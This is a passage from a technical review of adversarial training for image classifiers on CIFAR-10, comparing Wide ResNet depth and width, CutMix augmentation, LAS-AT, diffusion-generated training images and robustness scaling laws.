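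They also didn't report a result under the final recipe for WRN-46-20, the natural comparison from their own grid. With the plain recipe on CIFAR-10 alone, WRN-46-20 was 0.33 points ahead of WRN-34-20. With the final recipe, WRN-70-16 was ahead of WRN-34-20 by 0.34 points. If WRN-46-20 kept its lead under the final recipe, it would be about level with WRN-70-16, and the 24 additional layers in WRN-70-16 would have been no better than the extra width in WRN-46-20.

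The observed gain of 0.34 points is below the about 1.3 points expected for this step from the grid's average rates. The shortfall could be noise, or deepening such wide networks may help less. One pair of networks is not enough to tell which, but the same research group trained both shapes again the following year.

### CutMix and a second look at size

In *Fixing Data Augmentation to Improve Adversarial Robustness* (March 2021), Rebuffi, Gowal and colleagues kept TRADES, weight averaging and SiLU but changed the data augmentation. The usual method pads each image, crops it at random and sometimes flips it. They added CutMix, which replaces a rectangular patch of an image with a patch from another image.

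Earlier attempts to improve adversarial training with stronger augmentation had mostly failed. Rebuffi and colleagues succeeded by combining stronger augmentation with weight averaging. CutMix, one such augmentation, prevents robust overfitting, so the average can include many versions of the network from late in training that are about equally robust.

These versions also make different mistakes. *Data Augmentation Can Improve Robustness*, the conference version of the CutMix work by Rebuffi, Gowal and colleagues, compares three snapshots from one training run. Their robust accuracy was nearly equal, between 52.93% and 53.17%, but on the 10,000 test images each made an average of 888 errors that neither of the other two made. Averaging the snapshots' weights works somewhat like taking a vote among their predictions.

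The group trained four sizes of Wide ResNet with the same settings, including 400 epochs when using CIFAR-10 alone. They also trained the smallest and largest with external images. The robust accuracies below are under AA+MT.

| Network | Weights (millions) | Crops, CIFAR-10 only (%) | CutMix, CIFAR-10 only (%) | Crops, with external images (%) | CutMix, with external images (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
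| WRN-28-10 | 36.4 | 54.44 | 57.50 | 63.05 | 62.06 |
| WRN-34-10 | 46.1 | 55.13 | 58.09 | – | – |
| WRN-34-20 | 184.4 | 55.69 | 59.25 | – | – |
| WRN-70-16 | 266.7 | 57.17 | 60.07 | 65.88 | 66.56 |

On CIFAR-10 alone, going from the smallest network to the largest added 2.73 points with crops and 2.57 with CutMix. With external images and crops, it added 2.83. The benefit of size was nearly the same with and without external data once both comparisons used the same pair of networks. Using this pair also avoids the 2020 comparison's uncertainty about image selection, because Rebuffi and colleagues trained both networks on Carmon and colleagues' images.

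CutMix added between 2.90 and 3.56 points at every size on CIFAR-10 alone, slightly more than the gain from multiplying the number of weights by seven. WRN-28-10 with CutMix outperformed WRN-70-16 without it, by 57.50% to 57.17%, surpassing the record the larger network had set five months earlier.

WRN-70-16 led WRN-34-20 by 1.48 points with crops and 0.82 with CutMix, compared with 0.34 in 2020. With crops, the gap widened because WRN-34-20 dropped from 56.82% to 55.69%, while WRN-70-16 barely changed (57.17% against 57.14% under AA+MT). Longer training may have suited WRN-34-20 less well, or chance may have affected one of its two results.

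The four sizes also allow a rough estimate of the effect of depth separately from width. WRN-34-10 and WRN-34-20 differ only in width. If robust accuracy rises by a fixed amount each time added width doubles the number of weights, a hypothetical WRN-34-16 would reach about 55.5% with crops and 58.9% with CutMix. WRN-70-16 has the same width but 2.26 times as many weights because it has more layers.

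| Estimated gain per parameter doubling (points) | Crops | CutMix |
|---|---|---|
| Through width, WRN-34-10 to WRN-34-20 | 0.3 | 0.6 |
| Through depth, estimated WRN-34-16 to WRN-70-16 | 1.4 | 1.0 |

Adding depth helps more than adding width in both cases, as it did in the grid. This comparison extends to 70 layers, but it relies on a network that nobody trained. If the larger networks vary as much between runs as WRN-28-10, whose standard deviation was 0.39 points with crops and 0.24 with CutMix, the advantage of depth is about 2.1 standard errors with crops and 1.3 with CutMix. The evidence favours depth but does not rule out equal gains from width.

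Rebuffi and colleagues also trained ResNet-18 and ResNet-34, which have the same channels in each stage but different numbers of layers. ResNet-34 has nearly twice the weights, and its robust accuracy was 2.00 points higher with crops and 2.52 points higher with CutMix. Both networks are smaller than any Wide ResNet in the table. Adding layers helped at that scale, but without a wider ResNet-18 for comparison, the results don't show whether it helps more than adding channels.

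With external images, CutMix lowered the robust accuracy of WRN-28-10 by 0.99 points and raised that of WRN-70-16 by 0.68. Rebuffi and colleagues attributed this difference to the smaller network having too little capacity to benefit from so much varied data. When both networks use CutMix, WRN-70-16 leads by 4.50 points, but part of that gap exists because CutMix hurts WRN-28-10. When each network uses the augmentation that suits it best, the gap is 3.51 points.

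The WRN-70-16 with CutMix and external images scored 66.58% under AutoAttack. As of April 2026, it still ranked eleventh on RobustBench, and all ten entries above it used generated images. The leaderboard doesn't list the WRN-70-16 that reached 60.07% with CutMix on CIFAR-10 alone.

### LAS-AT

A year later, Jia, Zhang and colleagues (2022) adopted WRN-70-16 in *LAS-AT* to compete with the 2020 record for training on CIFAR-10 alone. Ordinary adversarial training uses the same attack settings for every image. In LAS-AT, a second network, a ResNet-18, chooses the perturbation limit, step size and number of steps for each image.

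This second network learns to choose attacks that raise the classifier's loss and that, after one training update, leave the classifier more accurate on both clean and attacked images. The chosen attacks tend to become stronger as the classifier becomes more robust. The strongest version of the method adds Wu and colleagues' weight perturbation.

On RobustBench, this version has 56.26% robust accuracy with WRN-34-10 and 57.61% with WRN-70-16, a gain of 1.35 points with 5.8 times as many weights. Rebuffi and colleagues had found gains of about 2.0 points between the same two sizes with both crops and CutMix.

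But the smaller network's score is uncertain. Jia and colleagues report only 55.52% for WRN-34-10, which would raise the gain from size to 2.09 points. Their network also has a clean accuracy of 87.74%, compared with 84.98% for the leaderboard entry, so the two scores must come from different trained networks. The supplement gives one set of training settings for this version, with 200 epochs and a batch size of 128. It lists no separate settings for WRN-70-16, so the two sizes were probably trained the same way.

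LAS-AT used the 70-layer network to improve on the 2020 record by 0.41 points, but later training recipes overtook it with smaller networks. RobustBench lists a WRN-34-10, which has about a sixth of the weights of WRN-70-16, at 58.04% robust accuracy and a WRN-34-20 at 58.09%, both trained without added images. When training used only CIFAR-10, a better recipe could therefore make up for the one to three points that the larger architecture usually gains.

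### Other datasets and the ℓ2 limit

Researchers also trained networks of two sizes the same way in a few other settings. CIFAR-100 has as many images as CIFAR-10 but 100 classes, and SVHN contains photographs of house numbers. The ℓ2 limit restricts the overall size of a perturbation (the square root of the sum of its squared changes) instead of the change to each colour value. The ℓ2 results below are for CIFAR-10 with a limit of 128/255.

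| Setting | Smaller network | Larger network | Gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100, crops | WRN-28-10, 28.75% | WRN-70-16, 30.62% | +1.87 |
| CIFAR-100, CutMix | WRN-28-10, 30.50% | WRN-70-16, 33.24% | +2.74 |
| CIFAR-100, LAS-AT | WRN-34-10, 30.77% | WRN-34-20, 31.92% | +1.15 |
| SVHN, 2020 recipe | WRN-28-10, 56.83% | WRN-34-20, 58.02% | +1.19 |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ2 limit, CutMix | WRN-28-10, 76.12% | WRN-70-16, 76.66% | +0.54 |

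The CIFAR-100 results with crops and CutMix and the ℓ2 result come from Rebuffi and colleagues, the LAS-AT result from Jia and colleagues, and the SVHN result from Gowal and colleagues. The larger network was more robust in every case. Going from WRN-28-10 to WRN-70-16 added a similar number of points on CIFAR-100 and CIFAR-10, but robust accuracy was only about half as high on CIFAR-100, so the relative gain there was larger.

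Under the ℓ2 limit, the gain was much smaller and may be little more than noise, since only one pair of results was published. Without CutMix, the gap under this limit was about 1.9 points, but the WRN-70-16 was from 2020, while the group had retrained the WRN-28-10 for longer.

None of these pairs isolates depth. The LAS-AT pair on CIFAR-100 changes only the width, and the other four change both dimensions.

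### Training time

In Gowal and colleagues' basic setup on CIFAR-10 alone, WRN-28-10 reached its best validation accuracy after 1 hour and 15 minutes, and WRN-70-16 after 4 hours. The larger network took about 3.2 times as long, although it needs 7.4 times as many multiplications per image, probably because its larger layers used the processors more fully. The ratio is approximate, since complete training runs of the matched pair took about five hours even though those networks are little more than half the size of WRN-70-16.

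Better training recipes also take more time, but they add less than moving to WRN-70-16 does. Rebuffi and colleagues trained WRN-28-10 with CutMix and twice as many passes through the data in an average of 2.5 hours on the same hardware. In tests by Jia and colleagues, LAS-AT lengthened the training of a ResNet-18 by 40%, from 261 to 365 minutes. Unlike a better recipe, WRN-70-16 also requires extra computation for every image it classifies after training.

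## Small and large networks trained on generated images

From 2021 on, the most robust networks trained without external data all used generated images. The 80 Million Tiny Images collection had been withdrawn because it contained offensive images, but a generative model trained only on CIFAR-10 can supply as many new images as a researcher wants.

Generated images could also change how much a larger network helps. On CIFAR-10 alone, robust overfitting occurs even with WRN-28-10, so a larger network has little more to learn from the data. Adding millions of generated images reduces the overfitting and gives a larger network more to learn from. If that matters in practice, the advantage of WRN-70-16 over WRN-28-10 should grow with the number of generated images.

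### Sampling, labelling and mixing the images

A diffusion model starts from random noise and removes a little of it at each step until an image remains. Rebuffi and colleagues used an early one, the denoising diffusion probabilistic model (DDPM), to make a million images, 100,000 per class. DDPM images come without labels, so a non-robust classifier trained on CIFAR-10 labelled them. The labelling classifier in *Improving Robustness using Generated Data*, which extends this work, has a test accuracy of 95.68%.

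Each training batch then combines the two kinds of images in a fixed ratio. If α is the share of CIFAR-10 images, training minimises

α × (robust loss on CIFAR-10 images) + (1 − α) × (robust loss on generated images)

Rebuffi and colleagues used α = 0.3, the same 3:7 mix as in the 2020 recipe for external images. An epoch is still 50,000 images, 15,000 from CIFAR-10 and 35,000 generated, regardless of the size of the generated pool. With a million generated images, each CIFAR-10 image therefore appears about 8.6 times as often as each generated one.

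The gain in robust accuracy depends heavily on the generative model. With the best mixing ratio for each model, DDPM images raised the robust accuracy of WRN-28-10 by 6.29 points, while BigGAN and VDVAE images raised it by 1.55 and 1.07. Of the three, only DDPM prevented robust overfitting. *Improving Robustness using Generated Data* reports that even very blurry images, sampled from a Gaussian distribution fitted to each class, gave a gain of 0.93 points.

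Wang, Pang and colleagues (2023), in *Better Diffusion Models Further Improve Adversarial Training*, switched to a newer diffusion model, EDM. It generates images of a requested class, so the images need no separate labelling. For a pool of one million images, they sampled five million and kept the 20% of each class that an ordinary classifier scored highest. They kept every image for larger pools, and lowered α to 0.2 in their main experiments.

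Researchers usually measure the quality of generated images by the Fréchet inception distance (FID), which compares their statistics with those of real images, and a lower FID is better. The EDM images had an FID of 1.82, compared with 3.28 for the DDPM images in earlier work.

### Robust overfitting and the capacity of WRN-28-10

Wang and colleagues trained WRN-28-10 for 400 epochs with pools of different sizes. The robust accuracies below are under AutoAttack.

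| Generated images | Best epoch | Robust accuracy at best epoch (%) | Robust accuracy at last epoch (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 91 | 54.37 | 45.29 |
| 50,000 | 171 | 55.71 | 48.85 |
| 100,000 | 274 | 58.85 | 53.42 |
| 200,000 | 365 | 59.91 | 59.11 |
| 500,000 | 395 | 62.76 | 62.77 |
| 1 million | 394 | 63.35 | 63.50 |
| 5 million | 395 | 64.05 | 64.05 |
| 50 million | 395 | 64.53 | 64.51 |

Without generated images, WRN-28-10 peaked in the first quarter of training and then lost nine points. Adding 500,000 generated images eliminated this overfitting, but using a hundred times as many added only another 1.77 points. Wang and colleagues concluded that WRN-28-10 had too little capacity to use all the images, so they used WRN-70-16 for their best results.

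But short training could explain much of the same slowdown. Training draws 35,000 generated images per epoch, or 14 million over 400 epochs. Each image in a pool of one million is drawn 14 times on average, while most images in a pool of 50 million are never drawn. With so few draws, a pool of 50 million could hardly help more than one of 20 million, whatever the size of the network.

Longer training helped the small network. With 20 million images and a batch size of 2,048, WRN-28-10 reached 63.69% after 400 epochs, 65.66% after 800 and 67.14% after 1,600. Another 800 epochs added only 0.17 points. WRN-28-10 could therefore benefit from many more images than the 400-epoch runs suggested, but it was close to a limit at about 67%.

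### Pairs of networks trained alike

Four studies trained both WRN-28-10 and WRN-70-16 on generated images. Rebuffi and colleagues used a million DDPM images, with and without CutMix. *Improving Robustness using Generated Data* used 100 million and trained for 2,000 epochs.

Pang, Lin and colleagues (2022), in *Robustness and Accuracy Could Be Reconcilable by (Proper) Definition*, also used a million DDPM images but changed the loss. Ordinary adversarial training pushes a network to predict the same class probabilities for every permitted perturbation of an image. Pang and colleagues argue that this makes predictions too smooth, because the true probabilities can change slightly as the image changes. Their alternative, SCORE, compares each prediction with the true probabilities for the same perturbed image.

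Those true probabilities are unknown, but Pang and colleagues proved that if the loss is a distance metric, the ordinary robust loss differs from SCORE by at most a constant. They therefore keep the usual training procedure but replace the Kullback–Leibler divergence with the squared difference between the probabilities, which has a similar guarantee.

Wang and colleagues' two best networks can't be compared fairly because they were trained differently. The WRN-28-10 reached 67.31% with 20 million images and 2,400 epochs, and the WRN-70-16 reached 70.69% with 50 million images and 2,000 epochs. Their tables also contain one pair with the same images, epochs and batch size, and one with the same number of images and epochs but different batch sizes. The table below includes both, along with a less closely matched pair in which each network had 50 million images.

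The step from WRN-28-10 to WRN-70-16 is 2.87 parameter doublings. All robust accuracies are under AutoAttack.

| Images and recipe | Number of images | Epochs | WRN-28-10 (%) | WRN-70-16 (%) | Gain (points) | Gain per parameter doubling (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DDPM, crops | 1 million | 800 | 60.73 | 63.62 | +2.89 | 1.0 |
| DDPM, CutMix | 1 million | 800 | 60.75 | 64.25 | +3.50 | 1.2 |
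| DDPM, longer training | 100 million | 2,000 | 63.44 | 66.11 | +2.67 | 0.9 |
| DDPM, squared-error loss | 1 million | 400 | 61.04 | 63.35 | +2.31 | 0.8 |
| EDM, fully matched | 1 million | 400 | 63.35 | 65.54 | +2.19 | 0.8 |
| EDM, different batch sizes | 5 million | 800 | 65.53 | 67.92 | +2.39 | 0.8 |
| EDM, different batch sizes and epochs | 50 million | 1,600 and 2,000 | 67.17 | 70.69 | +3.52 | 1.2 |

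The number of epochs in the first row comes from Rebuffi and colleagues. *Improving Robustness using Generated Data* gives the same accuracies but lists 400 epochs. Both networks in the row evidently had the same schedule, so this discrepancy does not affect the gain from size.

The accuracies for the squared-error loss come from RobustBench. Wang and colleagues list 61.51% and 63.74% for the same study, with slightly lower clean accuracies, so the two sets of figures probably belong to different trained networks. The gain from size is nearly the same in their figures, at 2.23 points.

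The mismatches in the last two rows probably matter little. When Wang and colleagues trained WRN-28-10 with five million images, raising the batch size from 512 to 1,024 added 0.08 points, and raising it to 2,048 added another 0.21. With 20 million images, going from 1,600 to 2,000 epochs added 0.08 points. Unless WRN-70-16 responds very differently, these effects are too small to explain much of a gap of 2.39 or 3.52 points.

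Random variation between runs is a smaller concern here than in the earlier comparisons. Wang and colleagues trained WRN-28-10 five times with a million generated images and got 63.35 ± 0.12%, whereas ten runs without generated images had varied by 0.39 points. If WRN-70-16 varies equally little, the difference between the two networks has a standard deviation of about 0.17 points, and every gain in the table is far too large to be due to chance.

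### More images, better images and the value of size

On average, going from WRN-28-10 to WRN-70-16 added about as much with generated images as without them. The seven gains with generated images range from 2.19 to 3.52 points and average 2.8. Without generated images, the gain was 2.73 points with crops, 2.57 with CutMix, and 2.83 with external images and crops.

The results for larger pools disagree. When the DeepMind group increased the pool from one million DDPM images to 100 million and trained for longer, the gain from using the larger network fell from 2.89 to 2.67 points. In the experiments by Wang and colleagues, the gain grew from 2.19 points with one million images to 3.52 with 50 million. That increase of 1.33 points is more than five times its standard deviation if each network's result has a standard deviation of 0.12 points. But the number of epochs rose along with the number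 of images, so the larger network may have benefited from the longer training, the additional images or both.

The same pairs exist for CIFAR-100 and for the ℓ2 limit on CIFAR-10.

| Setting | Images | WRN-28-10 (%) | WRN-70-16 (%) | Gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | 1 million DDPM, CutMix | 32.06 | 34.64 | +2.58 |
| CIFAR-100 | 1 million DDPM, squared-error loss | 31.40 | 33.65 | +2.25 |
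| CIFAR-100 | 1 million EDM | 35.65 | 38.69 | +3.04 |
| CIFAR-100 | 50 million EDM, longer training | 38.83 | 42.67 | +3.84 |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ2 limit | 1 million DDPM, CutMix | 78.80 | 80.42 | +1.62 |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ2 limit | 1 million EDM | 79.98 | 81.16 | +1.18 |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ2 limit | 50 million EDM, longer training | 83.63 | 84.86 | +1.23 |

On CIFAR-100, the gain from using a larger network grew by 0.80 points with 50 million images and longer training. Under the ℓ2 limit, the gain hardly changed. The pairs of networks trained on 50 million images have the same mismatch in epochs and batch size as the CIFAR-10 pairs.

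Too little capacity does seem to limit much smaller networks. *Improving Robustness using Generated Data* reports 58.63% robust accuracy for a ResNet-18, which has about 11 million weights, trained with 100 million generated images. Compared with training on CIFAR-10 alone, the generated images added 7.9 points for ResNet-18 and 8.9 for WRN-28-10, but only 9.0 for WRN-70-16, which is seven times the size of WRN-28-10.

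There is also a theoretical reason why better images might make size less valuable. *Improving Robustness using Generated Data* argues that a network of limited capacity needs training images that closely match the real distribution, because unrealistic ones use up some of that capacity. A network of unlimited capacity needs only accurate labels and images that cover the real distribution, even if most of them are poor.

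To test this, the group treated BigGAN images as real and trained networks on a mixture of 99% blurry Gaussian images and 1% BigGAN images. When the BigGAN images covered all ten classes, WRN-70-16 was 17.37 points more robust than ResNet-18 on unseen BigGAN images. When the training images closely matched the test distribution, performance differed much less between small and large networks.

On CIFAR-10, however, real improvements in image quality have not increased the gain from using a larger network. Pang and colleagues and Wang and colleagues both used a million images, 400 epochs and a batch size of 512. Moving from DDPM to EDM images raised the robust accuracy of WRN-28-10 from 61.04% to 63.35% and that of WRN-70-16 from 63.35% to 65.54%. The gain from size was 2.31 points with the worse images and 2.19 with the better ones. The two studies also used different loss functions, so the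 comparison doesn't isolate the effect of image quality. On CIFAR-100, the same comparison shows a larger gain from size with the better images.

Less accurate labels reduced the benefit of using a larger network. When the DeepMind group labelled its DDPM images with a classifier that was only 74.47% accurate, WRN-28-10 reached 58.15% robust accuracy under AA+MT and WRN-70-16 reached 59.83%, a gap of 1.68 points. With the usual labels, the gap was 2.85 points. The worse labels lowered the larger network's accuracy by 3.75 points and the smaller one's by 2.58, perhaps because greater capacity also makes it easier to learn wrong labels.

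### Gains from data and gains from size

WRN-70-16 set four records for robust accuracy without external data: 57.20% in 2020, 64.25% and then 66.11% in 2021, and 70.69% in 2023. The architecture stayed the same, so none of this 13.49-point increase came from a larger network. Using WRN-28-10 instead for any of the last three records would have lowered robust accuracy by 2.7 to 3.5 points.

The next table separates some of the changes in data. The first row uses AA+MT and the others AutoAttack.

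| Change in training data | Gain, WRN-28-10 (points) | Gain, WRN-70-16 (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Adding 1 million DDPM images | +6.29 | +6.44 |
| From 1 million to 100 million DDPM images, with longer training | +2.71 | +2.49 |
| From 1 million DDPM to 1 million EDM images | +2.31 | +2.19 |
| From 100 million DDPM to 50 million EDM images | +3.73 | +4.58 |

Adding the first million images helped more than twice as much as a sevenfold increase in weights. Each later improvement in the data helped about as much as that increase, or somewhat more. The last row is a particularly good comparison for WRN-70-16, because both versions trained for 2,000 epochs with a batch size of 1,024. The two versions of WRN-28-10 differed in both settings.

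Some of these gains come from label smoothing, which Wang and colleagues also used. It trains the network towards slightly less certain labels and added 0.52 points in their tests. The effect of image quality is clearer when only the number of steps the diffusion model takes is changed. With five steps, the images were very poor, with an FID of 35.54, and WRN-28-10 reached a robust accuracy of 57.78%. Ten steps lowered the FID to 2.48 and raised accuracy to 62.81%. Improving these already good images with twenty steps helped much less, giving an FID of 1.82 and an accuracy of 63.35%.

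A lower FID also doesn't always mean that generated images will help more. In *Improving Robustness using Generated Data*, images from StyleGAN2, another generative model, had a lower FID than the DDPM images (2.57 against 3.15), but WRN-28-10 reached only 58.17% with them, compared with 60.73% with the DDPM images. The StyleGAN2 images were slightly closer to the training set than to the test set, which suggests some memorisation.

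Small networks trained on better data have repeatedly outperformed older, larger ones. The ResNet-18 trained with 100 million images reached 58.63%, while the 2020 WRN-70-16, which has about 24 times as many weights and was trained on CIFAR-10 alone, reached 57.20%. In 2023, a WRN-28-10 trained with EDM images reached 67.31%, higher than both the WRN-70-16 trained with 100 million DDPM images (66.11%) and the one trained with external images and CutMix (66.58%). RobustBench lists a later WRN-28-10 at 67.73%, which was also trained with 20 million generated images but used a different loss.

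Training a smaller network for longer can also compete with using a larger one. On the hardware Wang and colleagues used, an epoch took 3.45 minutes on four graphics processors for WRN-28-10 and 9.93 minutes on eight for WRN-70-16, so the larger network needed about 5.8 times as much computation per epoch. Training WRN-28-10 for 2,400 epochs instead of 400 took six times as much computation and added 3.62 points with 20 million images. Part of that gain arose because the batch size suited short training poorly. The gain over the best 400-epoch result with the same number of images was 3.04 points.

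Training the small network for more epochs therefore helped about as much as switching to the large one, for a similar increase in training compute, and the small network still took less compute to run afterwards. But the gains from longer training had nearly run out by 1,600 epochs, and WRN-70-16 was still more than three points ahead when both networks had long training and plenty of images. At that stage, using a larger network was one of the few remaining ways to improve.

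The best WRN-70-16 took about 14 days to train on eight processors, estimated from the time per epoch, while the best WRN-28-10 took under six days on four. Generating the images took less compute. Five million took 11 hours on four processors, so 50 million would take about four and a half days, and the same images can be reused in any number of training runs.

### Depth and width in these pairs

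Depth and width increase together in all these pairs, as in the earlier comparisons of WRN-28-10 with WRN-70-16. The results show that a larger network helps when training on generated images and that WRN-70-16 is an effective larger network, but they don't show that depth helps more than width.

The extra layers account for 1.52 of the 2.87 parameter doublings and the extra channels for 1.36. The fully matched gain of 2.19 points could come entirely from depth, at 1.4 points per doubling, or entirely from width, at 1.6. None of the four studies trained a WRN-28-27, which would be a good control because it has 266 million weights and no added layers.

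One comparison on ImageNet changes only the depth, since ResNet-50 and ResNet-152 have the same channels but different numbers of blocks. With a perturbation limit of 4/255, *Improving Robustness using Generated Data* reports robust accuracies of 42.57% for ResNet-50 and 44.44% for ResNet-152 without generated images, and 42.75% and 45.30% with five million of them. The gain from the added layers grew from 1.87 to 2.55 points, as expected if deeper networks make better use of additional images. But ResNet-152 also has more than twice as many weights, so its advantage could again be due to size alone.

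## Networks deeper than 70 layers and the scaling laws

Few adversarially trained Wide ResNets on CIFAR-10 have more than 70 layers. The DeepMind group trained one that differs from WRN-70-16 only in depth, so it is the most direct test of adding layers at that size. A group at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory later trained networks with 82 and 94 layers while studying how robustness grows with network size and the amount of data. One of these networks holds the current leaderboard record.

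### From 70 layers to 106

Rebuffi and colleagues trained a WRN-106-16 on a million DDPM images with CutMix. Its robust accuracy under AutoAttack was 64.64%, compared with 64.25% for WRN-70-16. Clean accuracy was almost the same, at 88.50% and 88.54%.

The 36 extra layers increase the number of weights by 56%, from 267 million to 415 million, or 0.64 doublings. The gain of 0.39 points is therefore about 0.6 points per doubling, half the 1.2 points per doubling gained by going from WRN-28-10 to WRN-70-16 with the same images and augmentation.

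The two networks were almost certainly trained with the same recipe. Rebuffi and colleagues label both "DDPM + CutMix" and describe one set of settings for training with generated images, including 800 epochs and a batch size of 1,024. They list no separate settings for WRN-106-16, which appears only in a table of attack results.

In that table, the accuracy of WRN-106-16 stays at 67.63% through the first three attacks of AutoAttack and drops by three points in the last, which barely lowers the accuracy of the other networks. The intermediate figures are probably a copying error, since AA+MT gives nearly the same final accuracy, 64.58%, without including the last attack.

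The gain is small enough for chance to matter. If each network's result has a standard deviation of 0.12 points, as in Wang and colleagues' five runs of WRN-28-10 with generated images, the gain is 2.3 times the standard deviation of the difference between two results. If each result's standard deviation is 0.24 points, as in ten runs with CutMix and no generated images, that ratio falls to 1.1. At the earlier rate of 1.2 points per doubling, WRN-106-16 would have gained 0.78 points, and the measured gain is half that.

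Uesato and colleagues had also gone from 70 to 106 layers, at a width multiplier of 8, and gained 1.26 points, or 2.0 per doubling of the weights. Their networks had a quarter of the weights and a different recipe. The gain at width 16 may therefore be smaller because the network was already large, and going to 106 layers may be no worse than any other way of adding weights. A WRN-70-20, which has 417 million weights, would have tested this, but Rebuffi and colleagues did not report one.

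### A scaling law for robust networks

A scaling law is a formula, fitted to many training runs, that predicts the loss from the size of the network and the amount of training data. In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) fitted such laws for adversarial training on CIFAR-10. They trained Wide ResNets of eight shapes.

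| Width multiplier | Depth (weights in millions) |
|---|---|
| 4 | 28 (6), 40 (9), 82 (20) |
| 12 | 28 (53), 58 (122), 82 (178) |
| 16 | 70 (267), 82 (316) |

Bartoldson and colleagues trained on images from three diffusion-type generators. By varying the generator and the number of sampling steps, they produced seven datasets with FIDs from 35.54 (worst) to 1.65 (best). They trained every network shape on 5, 10 and 30 million images from each dataset, and on 70 and 100 million from four of them. These runs used no CIFAR-10 images and, with rare exceptions, showed each generated image only once.

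For each run, they measured the TRADES loss on test images attacked with 40 steps of PGD. Their main formula for this loss is

L = A/N^α + B′/D^β + E′

where N is the number of weights and D the number of training images. The first term is the loss that a larger network could remove, and the second is the loss that more images could remove. E′ is what would remain with unlimited amounts of both. Image quality enters through

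B′ = B × (1 + FID)^ζ and E′ = E × (1 + FID)^ε

The fitted values are A = 6.69, B = 9.89, E = 0.48, α = 0.24, β = 0.23, ε = 0.16 and ζ = −0.28. Because ε is positive, worse images raise the part of the loss that scaling cannot remove. Because ζ is negative, adding images also reduces the loss less when the images are worse. The exponents α and β are nearly equal, so doubling the number of weights reduces the first term by about 15%, and doubling the number of images reduces the second by about the same percentage.

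Bartoldson and colleagues fitted the first five constants on the best image set and the two quality exponents on three others. The formula then predicted the losses on two held-out sets. It failed on the worst set, so they developed a second formula, in which networks overfit sooner on poor images. The two formulas support similar conclusions.

A straight line converts loss to accuracy:

robust accuracy ≈ 1.2575 − 0.7496 × L

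This is accuracy under the 40-step attack, which tends to be about a point higher than under AutoAttack.

The formula agrees well with results from other groups. From WRN-28-10 to WRN-70-16, the change in its first term predicts a gain of 2.9 points, and the seven pairs trained on generated images gained 2.8 on average. From WRN-70-16 to WRN-106-16, it predicts about 0.5 points, close to the measured 0.39. Any increase from 267 to 415 million weights should bring a gain of about this size, so the WRN-106-16 result is no evidence of a special penalty for depth. The gain from doubling the number of weights shrinks as networks grow, from about 1.2 points at the size of WRN-28-10 to 0.7 at the size of WRN-70-16.

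### Dividing compute between network and data

Training compute can go towards a larger network or more images. Bartoldson and colleagues found that the number of floating-point operations in a training run is within 1% of 7,822 × N × D for all their networks.

The constant follows from the structure of Wide ResNets. Each weight is used in about 145 multiplications per image, each paired with an addition. One adversarial training step with TRADES takes as much compute as 27 forward passes. Multiplying 145 by 2 and by 27 gives 7,830.

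Minimising the loss for a fixed number of operations C gives the best size and the best number of images:

N* ∝ C^a and D* ∝ C^b, with a = β/(α + β) and b = α/(α + β)

Bartoldson and colleagues report scaling exponents of a = 0.48 and b = 0.52, so with four times the compute, the optimal network size and dataset size both roughly double.

Worse images shift this balance towards larger networks, because adding more images helps less when they are poor. Bartoldson and colleagues estimated the exponents separately for each image set, directly from the training curves, and got a = 0.73 and b = 0.27 for the worst images, compared with a = 0.56 and b = 0.43 for a set with an FID of 1.76.

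By this standard, Wang and colleagues' record-setting WRN-70-16 was too large for the compute used to train it. It had 267 million weights and processed about 100 million images during training. For the same compute, the formula gives an optimal network of roughly 80 to 90 million weights, processing about three times as many images. The exact size matters little, since a network half the optimal size needs only about 10% more compute to reach the same loss.

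### What the scaling law leaves out

The formula includes the number of weights but not how they are arranged, so it predicts the same loss for a deep, narrow network and a shallow, wide one of equal size. The compute estimate does not depend on shape either.

The formula fits this well without including shape, so shape probably doesn't have a very large effect. But the eight networks are a poor test of smaller effects, because no two have the same number of weights and the larger ones are mostly both deeper and wider.

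The fit also excludes networks with fewer than 100 million weights when they trained on more than 10 million good images, because the small networks underfitted and did worse than predicted. Only WRN-58-12, WRN-82-12, WRN-70-16 and WRN-82-16 remain for large sets of good images. Every shallow network is missing from the setting in which the record models were trained. (Including the excluded runs hardly changes the constants.)

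Bartoldson and colleagues report only fits to the total number of weights, but the eight shapes could also be used to fit separate exponents for depth and width without new training runs. The three networks with a width multiplier of 12 differ only in depth, and those with 82 layers differ only in width.

### WRN-82-8 and WRN-94-16

Bartoldson and colleagues then used their formulas to choose sizes for new networks. They trained these networks on images from the three best sets, with one CIFAR-10 image for every seven generated ones.

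WRN-82-8 has 79 million weights. With the same training compute as Wang and colleagues' WRN-70-16, it reached 71.59% accuracy under AutoAttack, compared with 70.69% for WRN-70-16, and it needs less than a third of the computation to classify an image. It apparently trained on 349 million images, since the run with that many images is the only one listed that fits this compute budget.

WRN-94-16, with 366 million weights, trained on 500 million images, of which 300 million were distinct. It reached 73.71%. Another network, trained on generated images alone, reached 71.7%, so even without seeing any CIFAR-10 image during its own training it surpassed the 2023 record. (The generators had learned from CIFAR-10.)

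The scaling law lets us estimate how much of each gain came from size and how much from data. The next table applies the published constants to the three networks. Bartoldson and colleagues did not publish this breakdown. Because the constants are rounded, the predictions are only accurate to a few tenths of a point.

| Compared with Wang and colleagues' WRN-70-16 | WRN-82-8 | WRN-94-16 |
|---|---|---|
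| Number of weights | × 0.30 | × 1.37 |
| Images processed in training | × 3.5 | × 5 |
| Training compute | × 1.03 | × 6.9 |
| Predicted effect of size (points) | −1.61 | +0.35 |
| Predicted effect of more images (points) | +2.00 | +2.48 |
| Predicted effect of better images (points) | +0.14 | +0.14 |
| Predicted total (points) | +0.53 | +2.97 |
| Measured gain (points) | +0.90 | +3.02 |

Data accounts for nearly all of the record's gain. WRN-94-16 has the same width as WRN-70-16, so the 0.35 points predicted from size also estimates the contribution of its 24 extra layers. The rate measured for WRN-106-16 would give 0.3 points. Even at 1.4 points per doubling, the average for depth in the 2020 grid on CIFAR-10 alone, the extra layers would have added 0.6 points, a fifth of the total gain. Training WRN-70-16 on the same 500 million images would test this directly, but no such run was reported.

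WRN-82-8 outperformed the larger network. Its smaller size should have lowered its score by 1.6 points, but the additional images more than made up for this. The measured gain is about 0.4 points larger than predicted, possibly because of the network's unusual combination of depth and width.

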